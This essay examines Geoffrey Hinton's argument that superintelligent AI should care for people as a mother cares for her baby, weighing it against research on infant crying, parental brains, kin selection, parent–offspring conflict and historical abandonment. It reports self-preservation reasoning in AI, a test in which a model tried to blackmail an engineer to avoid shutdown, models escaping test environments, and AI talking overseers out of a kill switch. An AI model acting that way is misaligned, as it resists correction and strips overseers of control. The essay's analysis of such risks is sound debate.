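# Can care keep weaker beings safe under stronger ones? Geoffrey Hinton's mother-and-baby argument and its counterexamples

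## Hinton's argument from the mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on artificial neural networks, the learning systems behind today's AI. He left Google in 2023 and has since warned that AI may become more intelligent than people and take control from them. In 2025 he began to propose a remedy. He argues that a baby controlling its mother is the only known example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and that it works because the mother cares about the baby. He concludes that people should build superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, to care for them as a mother cares for her baby.

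Hinton's proposal addresses a long-standing problem in AI safety, which is how people could live safely beside machines they cannot outthink. Many developers hope to keep such machines obedient. Hinton thinks that hope is futile and would have people depend on the machines' goodwill. Whether he is right depends partly on facts about parasites, pets and governments, since any of these might supply the second example that he says is missing. It also depends on how far a relationship between two humans can guide the design of a machine.

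### From exception to model

Hinton first used the mother and baby to make a more pessimistic point, that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. He was listing the dangers of AI in an interview recorded on 6 December 2024 and published by the Nobel Prize as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. "The only good example I know of is a baby controlling a mother," he said, but he immediately added that there is "not much difference in intelligence" between them and that evolution had to put a lot of work into the arrangement. He drew no lesson from this exception for the design of AI. When he discussed how people might make AI behave well, he compared the AI to a child, which learns mainly from how its parents behave.

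Later that month he reversed the roles. *Regulations needed to stop AI being used for 'bad things'* (Wylie, 2024) reports that he asked BBC radio listeners to picture themselves beside a three-year-old, then said that "we'll be the three-year-olds" and the machines will be the grown-ups. This was still a warning, and he did not suggest that the grown-ups might be parents.

Hinton made that suggestion in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He told the audience that attempts to keep AI submissive would fail and that developers should build "maternal instincts" into it. *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan) reports that he called mother and baby "the right model" because it is "the only model we have" of a weaker being controlling a stronger one. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him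 on the alternative: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." Hinton added that he did not know how engineers would build in such instincts.

Hinton changed the argument again in an interview published on 30 December, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025). He asked what examples there are of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, then corrected himself. He said that Donald Trump is not much less intelligent than normal people, so he wanted examples of "much less intelligent things controlling much more intelligent things". He said the baby was the only example he knew and called it "the model we should aim at".

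The aside is a joke, but the word "much" matters. Rulers often command people cleverer than themselves, and without that word they would count as examples. But the word also makes it less clear that the baby counts. If mother and baby differ little in intelligence, as Hinton said in 2024, then they are not a case of the much less intelligent controlling the much more intelligent, and he has no example left. If they differ a great deal, he was wrong in 2024. Perhaps he had two measures in mind. A baby's brain is the same kind of organ as its mother's and will do most of what hers does within some years, but the baby can do far less than she can today. Both statements could then be true, but the baby would still differ from the case he cares about, since he does not expect people to grow up into the equals of a superintelligence.

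Hinton told Zhao that he had held the view "just for a few months" and that others had thought of it before him. He repeated it through much of 2026. Rogelberg (2026), *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*, quotes him as saying of AIs: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." Fortune published the article in March and had run an earlier version the previous August. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology outlet, he showed a slide at the DiscoveryX conference in Toronto stating that maternal AI would want people to reach "their full but rather limited potential". He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far".

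Hinton returned to Ai4 in August 2026, weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. He said people would not keep control of AI by "just outthinking them", but might still be able to make it care about people more than about itself, "because we're still in control" (Egan, *Godfather of AI*). On this account, people use the control they have now to instil the care they will later depend on. This also explains how Hinton can still describe AI as something people raise. In Vienna that October, he called for selected training data, so that an AI learns what good behaviour is before it encounters bad behaviour (News.at, *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*).

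At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, Hinton did not repeat the concession about intelligence. He said that a mother has far more ability and intelligence than her child, yet the child's crying can determine what she does, according to Magdaleno's report for the Spanish news agency EFE, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). In a Telegraph interview published the day before, he had said that humanity would be "toast" unless AI came to care about people. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) summarises the interview. Three days after the Tenerife talk, he gave the Vienna Gödel Lecture, a yearly public lecture in computer science. The host, TU Wien Informatics, had promised a way of "reframing the problem" of living with superintelligence in its notice, *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).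 In the lecture, he again asked for AIs that care more about people than about themselves.

Hinton put it more mildly in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, when he said there are "not many examples in nature" of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). That is close to what he said in Stockholm two years before.

### The steps of the argument

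Put together from these talks, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI will become much more intelligent than people.
2. An AI that acts on its own will try to stay in existence and to gain control, because both help with almost any other goal.
3. People will not be able to keep control of such an AI by outwitting it.
4. Only one example exists of a less intelligent being controlling a much more intelligent one: the baby and its mother.
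5. People should therefore build superintelligent AI on the pattern of the mother.

Hinton has given tentative dates for the first step. In the Nobel Prize interview, he put the chance of AI becoming smarter than people within four to 19 years at 50%. Krone's *KI-Pionier* reports that in Vienna he considered ten years a good estimate for superintelligence. Some researchers doubt that it will come at all, and BetaKit cites Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute, who expects physical limits on computing to slow progress first. The other steps concern what happens if Hinton is right about the first.

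He explained the second step to Zhao with the example of a trip to America. The traveller must first get to an airport, which is a subgoal. An AI that can form subgoals will work out that it can't achieve anything if it no longer exists, so it will try to survive even though nobody gave it that aim. Hinton cited a test in which an AI model read emails suggesting that an engineer was having an affair and might shut it down. The model then tried to blackmail the engineer.

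This reasoning also applies to a caring AI, because survival and control are just as useful to a machine whose whole aim is human welfare. A mother who wants her toddler to be safe wants control of the stairs, the stove and the front door. So if step 2 is sound, care would change what a superintelligence uses its control for, but people would still not have that control.

Hinton supports the third step mostly by pointing to AI's ability to persuade people. He dismisses the kill switch because a much cleverer AI could talk the person in charge of it out of using it. He points out that Trump did not enter the Capitol himself on 6 January 2021, but spoke to other people who did. According to Field, in the Toronto lecture Hinton compared human oversight to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". These examples count against trying to control a superintelligence by outwitting it,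 but count less against arrangements that do not depend on the weaker party's intelligence, such as setting several powerful agents to restrain one another. Hinton himself relies on such an arrangement when he suggests that other AI "mothers" would restrain a rogue one.

The conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that people will build superintelligence anyway. If they did not, they would not need it to care for them. Hinton has joined a call to ban its development, but he told the Toronto audience that AI is too useful for people to stop making it more powerful. The second is that engineers can put into a machine whatever evolution put into mothers. He offers no method for this beyond careful training, and IBTimes UK notes that researchers have not established one.

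### The uniqueness claim and the model claim

Hinton argues that a mother's care for her baby is the right model for superintelligent AI because mother and baby are the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Whether this is the only example and whether it is the right model need separate tests.

Even if the uniqueness claim is true, the model claim could be false. A mother might attend to her baby for reasons that no machine would share, namely common genes, hormones, and neighbours who would step in if she did not. Hinton himself mentioned social pressure on mothers at Ai4. If the arrangement depends on such things, its uniqueness is no reason to expect it to work in a computer.

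Someone could also reject Hinton's claim that a mother and her baby are the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and still prefer care. Possible counterexamples are a virus that alters the behaviour of the animal it infects and a slaveholder who commands people cleverer than himself. Their reason for preferring care could be that the virus often harms its host, and that the slaveholder relies on threats of violence that people could not carry out against a superintelligence.

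Hinton's first critics disputed the claim that a mother and her baby are a good model for AI and people. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who heads the company World Labs, told CNN that this was "the wrong way to frame it" and that nobody should give up human dignity and agency. Her objection applies even to a maternal AI that worked perfectly. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, preferred building collaborative relationships between people and AI to instilling human values in AI. The view of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was closer to Hinton's. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun described the proposal as a simplified version of his own, in which machines have fixed objectives that work like an animal's instincts. But his objectives included subservience to humans as well as empathy, and Hinton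 thinks subservience cannot last.

None of the three offered a second example of a weaker party controlling a stronger one. It is still worth looking for one, because Hinton chose the mother and baby partly because he considers them the only example. If other arrangements have kept weaker parties safe under stronger ones, care should be compared with them on its merits.

Hinton has worded the uniqueness claim in several ways, some harder to refute than others. A single counterexample would refute "the only model we have". If the claim is "the only good example I know of", he can reply that the counterexample is a poor one or that he had not heard of it. The December 2025 version, which uses "much" twice, is the most useful to test because it fits the gap Hinton expects between people and superintelligence.

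### Control, care and safety

Hinton's case passes between three ideas that ordinary speech runs together.

- **Control**: the weaker party can reliably change what the stronger party does, including when the stronger would otherwise do something else.
- **Care**: the stronger party values the weaker party's welfare for its own sake and acts on that.
- **Safety**: the weaker party keeps its life and basic interests over time, whoever decides.

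A baby whose crying gets its mother out of bed at three in the morning has control in this sense, since she would otherwise have slept. When the same baby cries at a vaccination, the mother holds it still for the needle, so it has care and safety but no control. Control without much safety is also common. For example, a toddler who can always get sweets by screaming has some power over his parents, but the sweets damage his teeth.

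The argument's weakness is that its uniqueness claim is about control, while its model claim is about care. Hinton begins by looking for cases in which the less intelligent control the more intelligent, and he ends by telling people to stop trying to be the boss. He can fairly reply that the baby controls the mother through her care, since its cry moves her because she cares about it. But then the baby's control extends only as far as her own view of what it needs. A superintelligence modeled on the mother would respond to human distress, but that alone would not make it do what people told it.

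Intelligence is also distinct from power. Intelligence is the ability to work out how to reach one's goals. Power is the ability to bring results about, even against resistance, and it can come from intelligence, muscle, money, weapons, law or numbers. Hinton tends to treat power as something that follows intelligence. He said on the radio in 2024 that machines never took over in the industrial revolution, although they were stronger than people, because "we had the intelligence". At Starmus he used chickens to make the point, saying that people think they are cleverer than chickens and so do not regard them as deserving rights. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that on a panel there he questioned whether intelligence ought to settle who has more rights, given that people may soon no longer be the most intelligent.

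A mother is both more intelligent and more powerful than her baby. The example is so striking because when she gets up in the night, she gives way to someone who could neither outwit nor force her. In other cases, the more intelligent party has less power. A company's owner may know far less than his engineers and still be able to dismiss them. He controls more intelligent people because he has more power, so his example is of little help to people who have lost that power. People are now in roughly the owner's position with AI, and Hinton expects this to end.

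### What a single example can show

One example is weak support for a general rule. Mother and baby are unusual among unequal pairs because they belong to one species and share half their genes, the gap between them closes as the baby grows, and other adults are usually watching. Hinton's explanation, that the mother cares, is plausible, but only a comparison with other cases could show that care, rather than these other features, keeps the baby safe. The more certain it is that the example is unique, the harder it is to make that comparison and learn why the arrangement works.

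Hinton's example rests on more than one observation, since billions of mothers have raised babies. They differ in how they respond, so researchers can study what strengthens or weakens the response. But the differences lie within a narrow range. No mother has exceeded her child in intelligence by as much as Hinton expects a superintelligence to exceed people, and none has been able to rewrite her own instincts.

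The example refutes the claim that more intelligent beings never act as less intelligent ones need them to. It also suggests a cause, which engineers could look for in other settings and perhaps try to reproduce. If the arrangement was as hard to evolve as Hinton says, others like it probably do not arise on their own, which supports his demand in Vienna that developers put as much effort into making AI kind as into making it clever. The lack of other examples in nature does not limit what people can design, since much engineering has no counterpart in nature.

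Five questions make it possible to compare the mother with other cases:

1. How large is the gap in intelligence?
2. What can the weaker party make the stronger do?
3. What holds the stronger party to it?
4. Could the stronger party remove that hold?
5. How do the weaker fare?

Hinton has answered the first question about the mother in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He answers the second with the baby's cry, and the third with hormones together with real concern. On the fourth, he says that most mothers would refuse to turn off their instincts, and he expects the same of a caring AI. On the fifth, he says only that evolution gave the baby its control so that it would survive and thrive, and he doesn't say how often babies do.

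## How a human infant gets care from its mother

A newborn human cannot feed itself, walk, or cling to its mother as a young monkey can. It depends on adults for everything and can bring them to it only with its voice and looks. Hinton attributes the mother's response to hormones and real concern. He also told Zhao that a mother finds crying unbearable and treating her baby kindly rewarding. Research supports much of this account but also suggests people who have never been pregnant can come to respond similarly.

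### Crying

Babies cry when they are hungry, uncomfortable or separated from their mothers. The sound of the cry also gives adults some indication of the baby's health. Some biologists think a strong cry evolved partly as evidence of vigour, since a sickly infant would struggle to produce one. *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry* (Bornstein, Putnick and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that during famines, infants who cry get better care, which improves their chances of survival.

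They also observed how mothers respond, by filming 684 first-time mothers at home for an hour each with their healthy babies, aged about five months, in Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Cameroon, France, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United States. They counted any crying, fussing or whining that lasted at least three seconds, and noted what the mother began to do within five seconds of its start. She might pick the baby up, talk to it, show affection, distract it, or "nurture" it, which in this study meant feeding, burping, cleaning or changing it.

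For each mother, Bornstein and colleagues calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of her starting an action just after a cry began divided by the odds of her starting it at other times. A ratio of 1 would mean that crying made no difference. The average ratio for picking the baby up was 5.6 across the 394 pairs with enough crying to analyse. Mothers also became somewhat more likely to talk to the baby, but less likely to do the other three things, including feeding it. The pattern was much the same in all 11 countries, although in one test the link between crying and picking up was stronger in South Korea than in Belgium.

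This is good evidence that crying changes what mothers do. It doesn't show how often mothers answer cries, because an odds ratio compares a mother's behaviour after cries with her behaviour at other times. A mother who hardly ever picks up a contented baby could have a high ratio and still leave many cries unanswered. Mothers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.7 around the average of 5.6. The researchers chose five seconds as the period to examine and did not measure it as a reaction time, although CNN (2017) reported that mothers respond "in just '5 seconds'". The mothers also knew a researcher was in the room filming them.

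Bornstein and colleagues also played recordings to 43 American mothers while scanning their brains with fMRI, which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen. Hearing their own baby cry produced more activity than hearing matched noise in regions involved in planning movement, producing speech and processing sound. That fits the home videos, in which mothers picked up and talked to their babies. But the women scanned were not the ones in the videos, and the researchers warn that a brain region can be active for many reasons, so the scans can't prove that a mother was about to reach for her child.

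Adults without children also react quickly to crying. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* describes an experiment using magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields and can track changes over milliseconds. Non-parents' brains responded differently to infant and adult cries within 100 to 200 milliseconds, probably before the listeners were conscious of the difference.

The response does not depend on recognising one's own child, or even one's own species. Bornstein and colleagues describe experiments in which mother deer approached a loudspeaker playing the distress calls of young marmots, seals, cats, bats and humans, as if to help a fawn. A response this broad protects the young, but other animals can exploit it, as cuckoo chicks do with their begging and cats perhaps do with their cries.

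### The infant's face and the parent's brain

A silent baby can also attract care. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that adults find certain features cute, including a large head, big eyes, a high forehead, chubby cheeks and a small nose and mouth. He called these features the baby schema and argued that they motivate adults to look after the young.

Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009), in *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*, tested whether these features engage the brain's reward system. They altered photographs of 17 infants to make two versions of each, one with a rounder face and bigger eyes and the other with a narrower face and smaller eyes. Sixteen women who had never given birth rated the faces for cuteness in a brain scanner. The women found the more babyish faces cuter, and these faces produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens,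 a region involved in anticipating rewards. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 122 students also felt more inclined to care for the infants with the more babyish faces.

None of the 16 women was a mother, so neither pregnancy nor kinship can explain their response. But all of them had babysat or had a younger sibling, and Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of evolution from those of culture. They also point out that people respond to the same features in teddy bears and the Volkswagen Beetle. Finding a baby's face rewarding to look at is also much less demanding than getting up every night for a year to care for the baby.

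The role of hormones in maternal care is less clear than Hinton's summary suggests. In animals, signals from the young release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the mother's nucleus accumbens, which motivates her to care for them. But the effects of oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and breastfeeding, are less straightforward. In *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces*, Bos, Spencer and Montoya (2018) gave 23 women without children a nasal dose of oxytocin and expected their brains to respond more strongly to infant faces. Instead, activity fell in several regions, including some that process reward. Women who have given birth may react differently, but the result counts against the idea that a single hormone simply triggers care.

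Pregnancy also changes the structure of the brain. A 2025 review, *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain*, reports that many studies have found significant reductions in the volume of grey matter, the tissue that holds most nerve-cell bodies. This need not be damage, since grey matter also shrinks in adolescence as the brain matures. The review describes changes in fathers too. One team scanned 16 of them twice in the first months after the birth and found less grey matter in some regions and more in others, including the amygdala, which helps detect what is emotionally important. The sample was small, but pregnancy cannot have caused these changes.

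Concern for the baby explains a mother's care better than a wish for her own comfort does, even if noise drives her to act and her brain rewards her for it. The discomfort may wake her, but if she wanted only to stop the noise, she could shut the door or put in earplugs. Most mothers instead try to find out what is wrong, for example by checking the baby's temperature. Hinton's remark that most mothers would refuse to have their instincts turned off also suggests concern for the baby, because a mother who cared only about her own comfort would agree to it.

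### Fathers who do the mothering

Mothers usually give birth to a baby and do most of the work of looking after it, so it is hard to tell which of the two shapes their response to the baby. *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences* (Abraham, Hendler and colleagues, 2014) separated birth from care by including gay fathers who were raising a baby without a mother. It compared them with heterosexual mothers who were their babies' main carers and heterosexual fathers who were secondary carers. Of the 89 parents, 48 were gay fathers (WTKR, *dads brains are ready to bond with kids*, 2014). In each gay couple, one man was the biological father through surrogacy and the other had adopted the child (NEJM Journal Watch). The researchers filmed the parents with their babies, measured their oxytocin, and scanned their brains as they watched videos of parents and infants together.

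The mothers showed more activity in regions that process emotion, while the secondary fathers showed more in regions used to work out what another person is thinking or feeling. The gay fathers showed both patterns, with amygdalas about as active as the mothers' and a superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in understanding other people, about as active as the secondary fathers'. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on direct childcare had stronger connections between these two regions. Ruth Feldman, one of the researchers, concluded that pregnancy and active parenting can each make the amygdala more sensitive.

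Abraham's team found no difference between biological and adoptive gay fathers in behaviour, oxytocin or brain activity, according to *Disentangling the Effect of Sex and Caregiving Role* (Giannotti, Gemignani and colleagues, 2022). With only about two dozen men in each group, the study could easily have missed a small difference, but it found no sign that a genetic tie was necessary for care.

It is less clear that looking after a baby caused the gay fathers' brain responses. Researchers did not assign these men to be main carers. Men who go through surrogacy or adoption usually want children very much, and their brains may have responded strongly to babies before they had any. The link between brain responses and hours of childcare could also arise because more responsive men choose to do more. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* (2026) reports that few researchers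 have repeated the design. Still, the gay fathers' responses are evidence that a parent can have a mother-like response to an infant without having been pregnant.

### The dispute over "maternal instinct"

Hinton's phrase "maternal instincts" drew criticism soon after he used it in Las Vegas. Dupré objected in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that Hinton wanted to copy something that may not exist. She wrote that many women feel no immediate bond with their newborn, and that research suggests the bond often develops over time. She quoted the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argued in a 2022 essay that the idea of a ready-made instinct in women was "constructed over decades by men selling an image of what a mother should be".

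Conaboy disputes the belief that selfless care is unique to women's biology and starts automatically at birth. The studies of fathers support her on the first point, and the variation among mothers supports her on the second. *Assessing Mothers' Postpartum Depression From Their Infants' Cry Vocalizations* reports that depression after birth affects 10–15% of mothers in high-income countries and up to 50% in poorer ones, and that it makes them less responsive to crying. These mothers may still love their children as much as other mothers do.

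Mothers' similar responses to crying in 11 countries do suggest a shared biological basis, as does the speed with which non-parents' brains distinguish an infant's cry. The US National Institutes of Health, where Bornstein worked, presented his team's findings as a sign that mothers' responses are "hard-wired" (NIH's word), but that goes too far even for his own study. In a small experiment in Italy, his team scanned the brains of six mothers and six women without children as they listened to crying. The childless women showed more activity in two of the relevant brain regions, and the researchers suggested that the mothers had learned from experience when and how to respond. They also wrote of "rapid plasticity in the maternal brain", meaning that it changes quickly with a new baby.

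The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Adults seem to start out ready to notice and approach infants, and pregnancy, hormones and practice can each strengthen that readiness. How much each contributes is still unclear. Conaboy's criticism applies to the claim that all mothers, and only mothers, have a fully formed bond from the start.

Much of Hinton's point survives if she is right. His argument requires that a stronger being can come to care about a weaker one and act on its signals. The carer's sex doesn't matter, nor does whether the care takes an hour or six months to develop. Care that grows with practice may even suit his argument better, since developers create AI systems by training them. But the critics weaken his picture of an instinct that engineers could build in and then rely on. If care depends partly on experience and on the carer's health, some carers will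 care much less than others, and a designer would need to know why. The carers in these studies also had human brains, so the results are weak evidence about whether a machine could learn to care.

### Why natural selection favours care

Care is expensive. A mother who feeds and guards one infant has less food and time for herself and for any other children. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection would favour such help despite its cost. His condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

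*rB > C*

Here *B* is the benefit to the recipient of help and *C* is the cost to the giver, both measured in reproductive success, roughly the number of surviving offspring. The term *r* is the relatedness between them, which is 0.5 for a mother and her child because the child has an even chance of inheriting any particular gene copy she carries.

Suppose a gene makes a mother more caring, and her care brings a benefit of 10 to her infant and a loss of 4 to herself. The infant has a half chance of carrying the gene, so the gene gains 0.5 × 10 = 5 through the infant. This exceeds the 4 it loses through the mother, so the gene spreads. If the infant were unrelated, *r* would be 0, and the gene would lose 4 and gain nothing. With these numbers, selection favours care only if relatedness is above 0.4. It would not favour the same care from an aunt, whose relatedness is 0.25, but it would if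 she lost 2 instead of 4.

The adoptive fathers cared for children with whom they had an *r* of 0. This is consistent with Hamilton's rule, which concerns the average effect of a gene over many generations, not anyone's motives. Parents don't need to know the value of *r*, because they respond to faces, cries and time spent together. In the small groups of early humans, most babies within earshot were probably relatives, so a tendency to respond to any nearby baby could have spread because it usually helped kin. Glocker and colleagues add that early humans probably shared childcare, which would have favoured adults who responded to babies other than their own.

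Hamilton's rule also qualifies Hinton's statement that evolution let the baby control its mother so that it would survive and thrive. In the rule, the infant's gain counts only half as much as the mother's loss. If her loss is large enough, selection favours giving less care. The rule also gives no reason to expect care to arise by itself in a machine, which shares no genes with people. Hinton accepts this, since he wants engineers to deliberately build in the kind of care that evolution gave mothers.

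### Whether the infant is in control

One argument that an infant controls its mother is that its crying gets her up at night when she would rather sleep. Ignoring the baby is also hard on her, because crying disrupts thought and may continue until she does something about it. On this view, the baby can control her without having a plan, just as a thermostat controls a boiler without one.

A smoke alarm may be a better comparison for a baby's cry. It also gets people out of bed when they would rather sleep, but it doesn't control the household. People get up because they want to live and the alarm alerts them to a danger. A mother already wants her baby to be well more than she wants to sleep, and the cry alerts her that something may be wrong.

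The thermostat and alarm comparisons lead to different conclusions when the mother decides that responding would be a mistake. Some parents let a baby cry for a while so that it learns to fall asleep alone. If they have made up their minds, the baby has no way to bring them other than crying. A parent, unlike a boiler, can decide that the signal doesn't call for a response, so the infant is more like the alarm than the thermostat.

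The infant also has little say in what its mother does once she arrives. In Bornstein's study, mothers tended to pick up a crying baby and talk to it, and were less likely than usual to start feeding or changing it straight away. They still had to work out what was wrong. A hungry baby cannot insist on milk if its mother thinks it has a stomach ache, and it cannot check whether she is right. It cannot dismiss her or appeal to anyone else, although other adults may hear it and step in. Crying harder can be dangerous, as Bornstein and colleagues note that it sometimes provokes an adult to violence.

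An infant can summon its mother fairly reliably but can hardly direct her, so it controls her only in a narrow sense. This serves the infant well because its mother has the knowledge and judgement it lacks and uses them on its behalf. But people who talk about controlling AI usually want to be able to stop it, or to make it do something it considers unwise, and no infant can do either to its mother.

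Hinton could insist that summoning help counts as control. He would then have to count other weak creatures that get help from cleverer ones by crying or begging, and the baby might no longer be the only example. If he requires more than summoning, the baby does not qualify and he has no example. Neither answer weakens his proposal that AI should care about people, because in both cases the baby gets help mainly because its mother cares about it.

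## Where a mother's interests part from her infant's

If an infant gets help mainly because its mother cares about it, its safety depends on how reliable her care is. Most mothers raise their children, often making great sacrifices to do so. But mothers have also abandoned infants in large numbers, and some have killed them. Evolutionary theory predicts that even a devoted mother will sometimes give less than her infant seeks, and the historical record suggests when a mother is likely to provide no care.

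### Why infants seek more than mothers give

In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers extended Hamilton's rule to explain why parents and children disagree, which biologists call parent–offspring conflict. A mother is equally related to all her children, including those she has not yet had, so selection favours mothers who divide their efforts to raise as many as possible. But a child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full brother or sister, so selection favours children who seek more from their mother than it is in her evolutionary interest to give.

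Suppose another month of nursing benefits an infant by 6 units and harms a future full sibling by 8, perhaps because the mother will conceive later and be weaker when she does. The mother's relatedness to each child is 0.5, so for her genes the benefit is 0.5 × 6 = 3 and the harm is 0.5 × 8 = 4. Selection therefore favours mothers who stop. For the infant's genes, the benefit is the full 6 and the harm to its sibling counts at half, or 4, so selection favours infants who try to keep nursing.

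More generally, if *B* is the benefit to the infant and *C* is the loss to the sibling, the mother gains from nursing while *B > C* and the infant gains while *B > C/2*. They disagree only when *B* is between *C/2* and *C*. If the sibling loses 8, mother and infant both gain from a month of nursing worth 10, and both lose from a month worth 3. Milk becomes less valuable to an infant as it learns to eat other food, so the two agree at first, disagree for a time around weaning, and then agree again. The disagreement lasts longer if the next child will have a different father. The infant's relatedness to that child is only 0.25, so the loss of 8 counts as 2 for the infant, and it gains from nursing until a month is worth less than that.

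Mother and infant can have conflicting interests without feeling any hostility, and a mother may hate to wean a crying child. The conflict suggests that crying will be an imperfect guide to need. If infants can benefit from getting more than it is in their mothers' interest to give, selection favours infants who cry harder than they need to and mothers who sometimes ignore the crying.

The theory is hard to test by observing behaviour. A toddler's tantrum at weaning fits it, but the toddler may just be hungry or upset. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, reported that many biologists were dissatisfied because the theory had produced few testable predictions. He had more hope for newer models, which tried to predict how a conflict would end as well as how large it could be.

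### Conflict in pregnancy

Some of the best evidence comes from pregnancy, when researchers can measure hormones and blood sugar. According to *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* (Furness, 2025), Trivers wrote mainly about weaning but suspected that mother and offspring might conflict even more over the baby's weight at birth. The evolutionary biologist David Haig developed the idea in *Genetic conflicts in human pregnancy* (1993), arguing that selection favours fetal genes that draw more nutrients from the mother and maternal genes that limit the transfer.

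Early in pregnancy, cells from the embryo invade the lining of the womb and remodel the mother's arteries there so that they can't constrict. She then cannot reduce the nutrients in the blood reaching the placenta without also depriving her own tissues. The placenta can also release hormones directly into her blood, including human placental lactogen (hPL). Haig proposed that hPL makes the mother's body less responsive to insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Her blood sugar then stays higher for longer after a meal, which leaves more for the fetus. Her body counters this by producing more insulin. If it cannot produce enough, she develops gestational diabetes.

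An experiment on mice supports part of this account. In *Fetal manipulation of maternal metabolism is a critical function of the imprinted Igf2 gene*, Lopez-Tello, Yong and colleagues (2023) removed the working copy of the gene *Igf2* from the hormone-producing cells of the placenta. They did this in whole litters, so that no normal fetus could make up for the loss, and examined the mothers about four-fifths of the way through pregnancy. Pregnant mice normally become resistant to insulin, but these mothers had not. Their fetuses weighed 9% less than normal and had 33% less sugar in their blood.

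The working copy of *Igf2* comes from the father, which also fits the theory. A male's genes gain when his own offspring get more from the mother, but they lose nothing if her later young by other males get less. Still, the experiment shows only that the placenta changes the mother's metabolism in ways that help the fetus. A mother also gains from well-fed young, so the change could partly serve her interests. It is also unclear how much hPL matters in people, since some babies who lacked the genes for it were born without complications.

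The placenta produces large quantities of growth-promoting hormones, but they have little overall effect because the mother's tissues counteract them. Furness sees this as a sign of conflict, because it is what one would expect if fetuses had evolved to produce more and more hormone while mothers evolved to respond less and less. *Selfish evolution of placental hormones* (2022) describes a similar proposal about chorionic gonadotropin, a hormone that helps sustain early pregnancy. A strong supply of it may once have shown that an embryo was healthy and worth the mother's investment. But embryos could then pass this test by producing a longer-lasting form of the hormone, and mothers could respond by requiring more.

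Furness suggests that mother and fetus also conflict over the timing of birth, because a fetus may gain from staying in the womb slightly longer than suits its mother. Among more than 3.5 million single births in the United States in 2022, the average pregnancy lasted 38.45 weeks, but newborns were least likely to die if born at 39 to 40 weeks. The average baby weighed 3,272 grams, but the death rate was lowest between 3,500 and 3,700 grams. These gaps could reflect a compromise between the baby's interests and the mother's. But illness can make babies both smaller and more likely to die, and very early births lower the averages, so the gaps are not proof of a compromise.

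If Haig is right, a fetus can alter its mother's blood sugar without her knowledge and whether or not she cares about the fetus, a kind of control that a baby does not have. But her body resists, and the conflict can make her ill. So the pair Hinton uses as an example of control through care is also an example of control without care, which works less well because the stronger party has evolved defences against it.

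### When mothers withdraw care

At birth the infant loses its direct access to the mother's blood, and she can stop providing for it altogether. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family* (2001), the American anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy examined what mothers have done with that choice. Her best-documented case is Paris, where police records show that women other than the mother nursed about 20,000 of the 21,000 babies born in 1780. Many parents sent their newborns to wet nurses in distant villages, and some of the babies died on the way.

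A baby's chance of survival depended heavily on what its parents could pay. About 80% survived if their mother or a live-in nurse fed them, compared with 60–70% of those whose parents paid a nurse in the countryside. In 1751, 68.5% of babies left at the city's foundling hospitals died in their first year, and by 1781 the figure was 85.7%. These hospitals took in many babies of poor or unmarried mothers and never had enough nurses.

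Hrdy disagrees with historians who concluded that mothers of the time did not care about their children and that maternal love is a social invention. Most of the women who used wet nurses belonged to working families that needed their labour, and she thinks they were trying to keep down the cost of raising a child. If they had wanted to be rid of their babies, they could have abandoned them for less than a nurse charged. She adds that because these women did not breastfeed, they missed much of the contact that strengthens a mother's attachment.

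An experiment in Paris supports her on the importance of contact. At La Maternité, a charity hospital, 24% of the women who gave birth in 1831 left their babies at the foundling home across the street. Reformers then forced one group of poor mothers to stay with their babies and breastfeed them for eight days, and the proportion who abandoned them fell to 10%. Nobody knows how many of the mothers gave up their babies later, and the experiment doesn't show whether the feeding, the delay or the time together made the difference.

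Some mothers have gone further and killed their newborns. Salon (1999) described two extreme cases from Hrdy's book *Mother Nature*. In one village in Papua New Guinea, parents killed 41% of the infants born alive between 1974 and 1978 (20 of about 49). Fifteen of the 20 were girls, which suggests that a preference for sons played a part as well as hardship. In another village, mothers killed nearly 38% of the babies born over three years, and many of these women later became devoted mothers. We cannot estimate a rate for humanity from single villages, and Hrdy warns that precise data on infanticide and neglect have always been hard to obtain.

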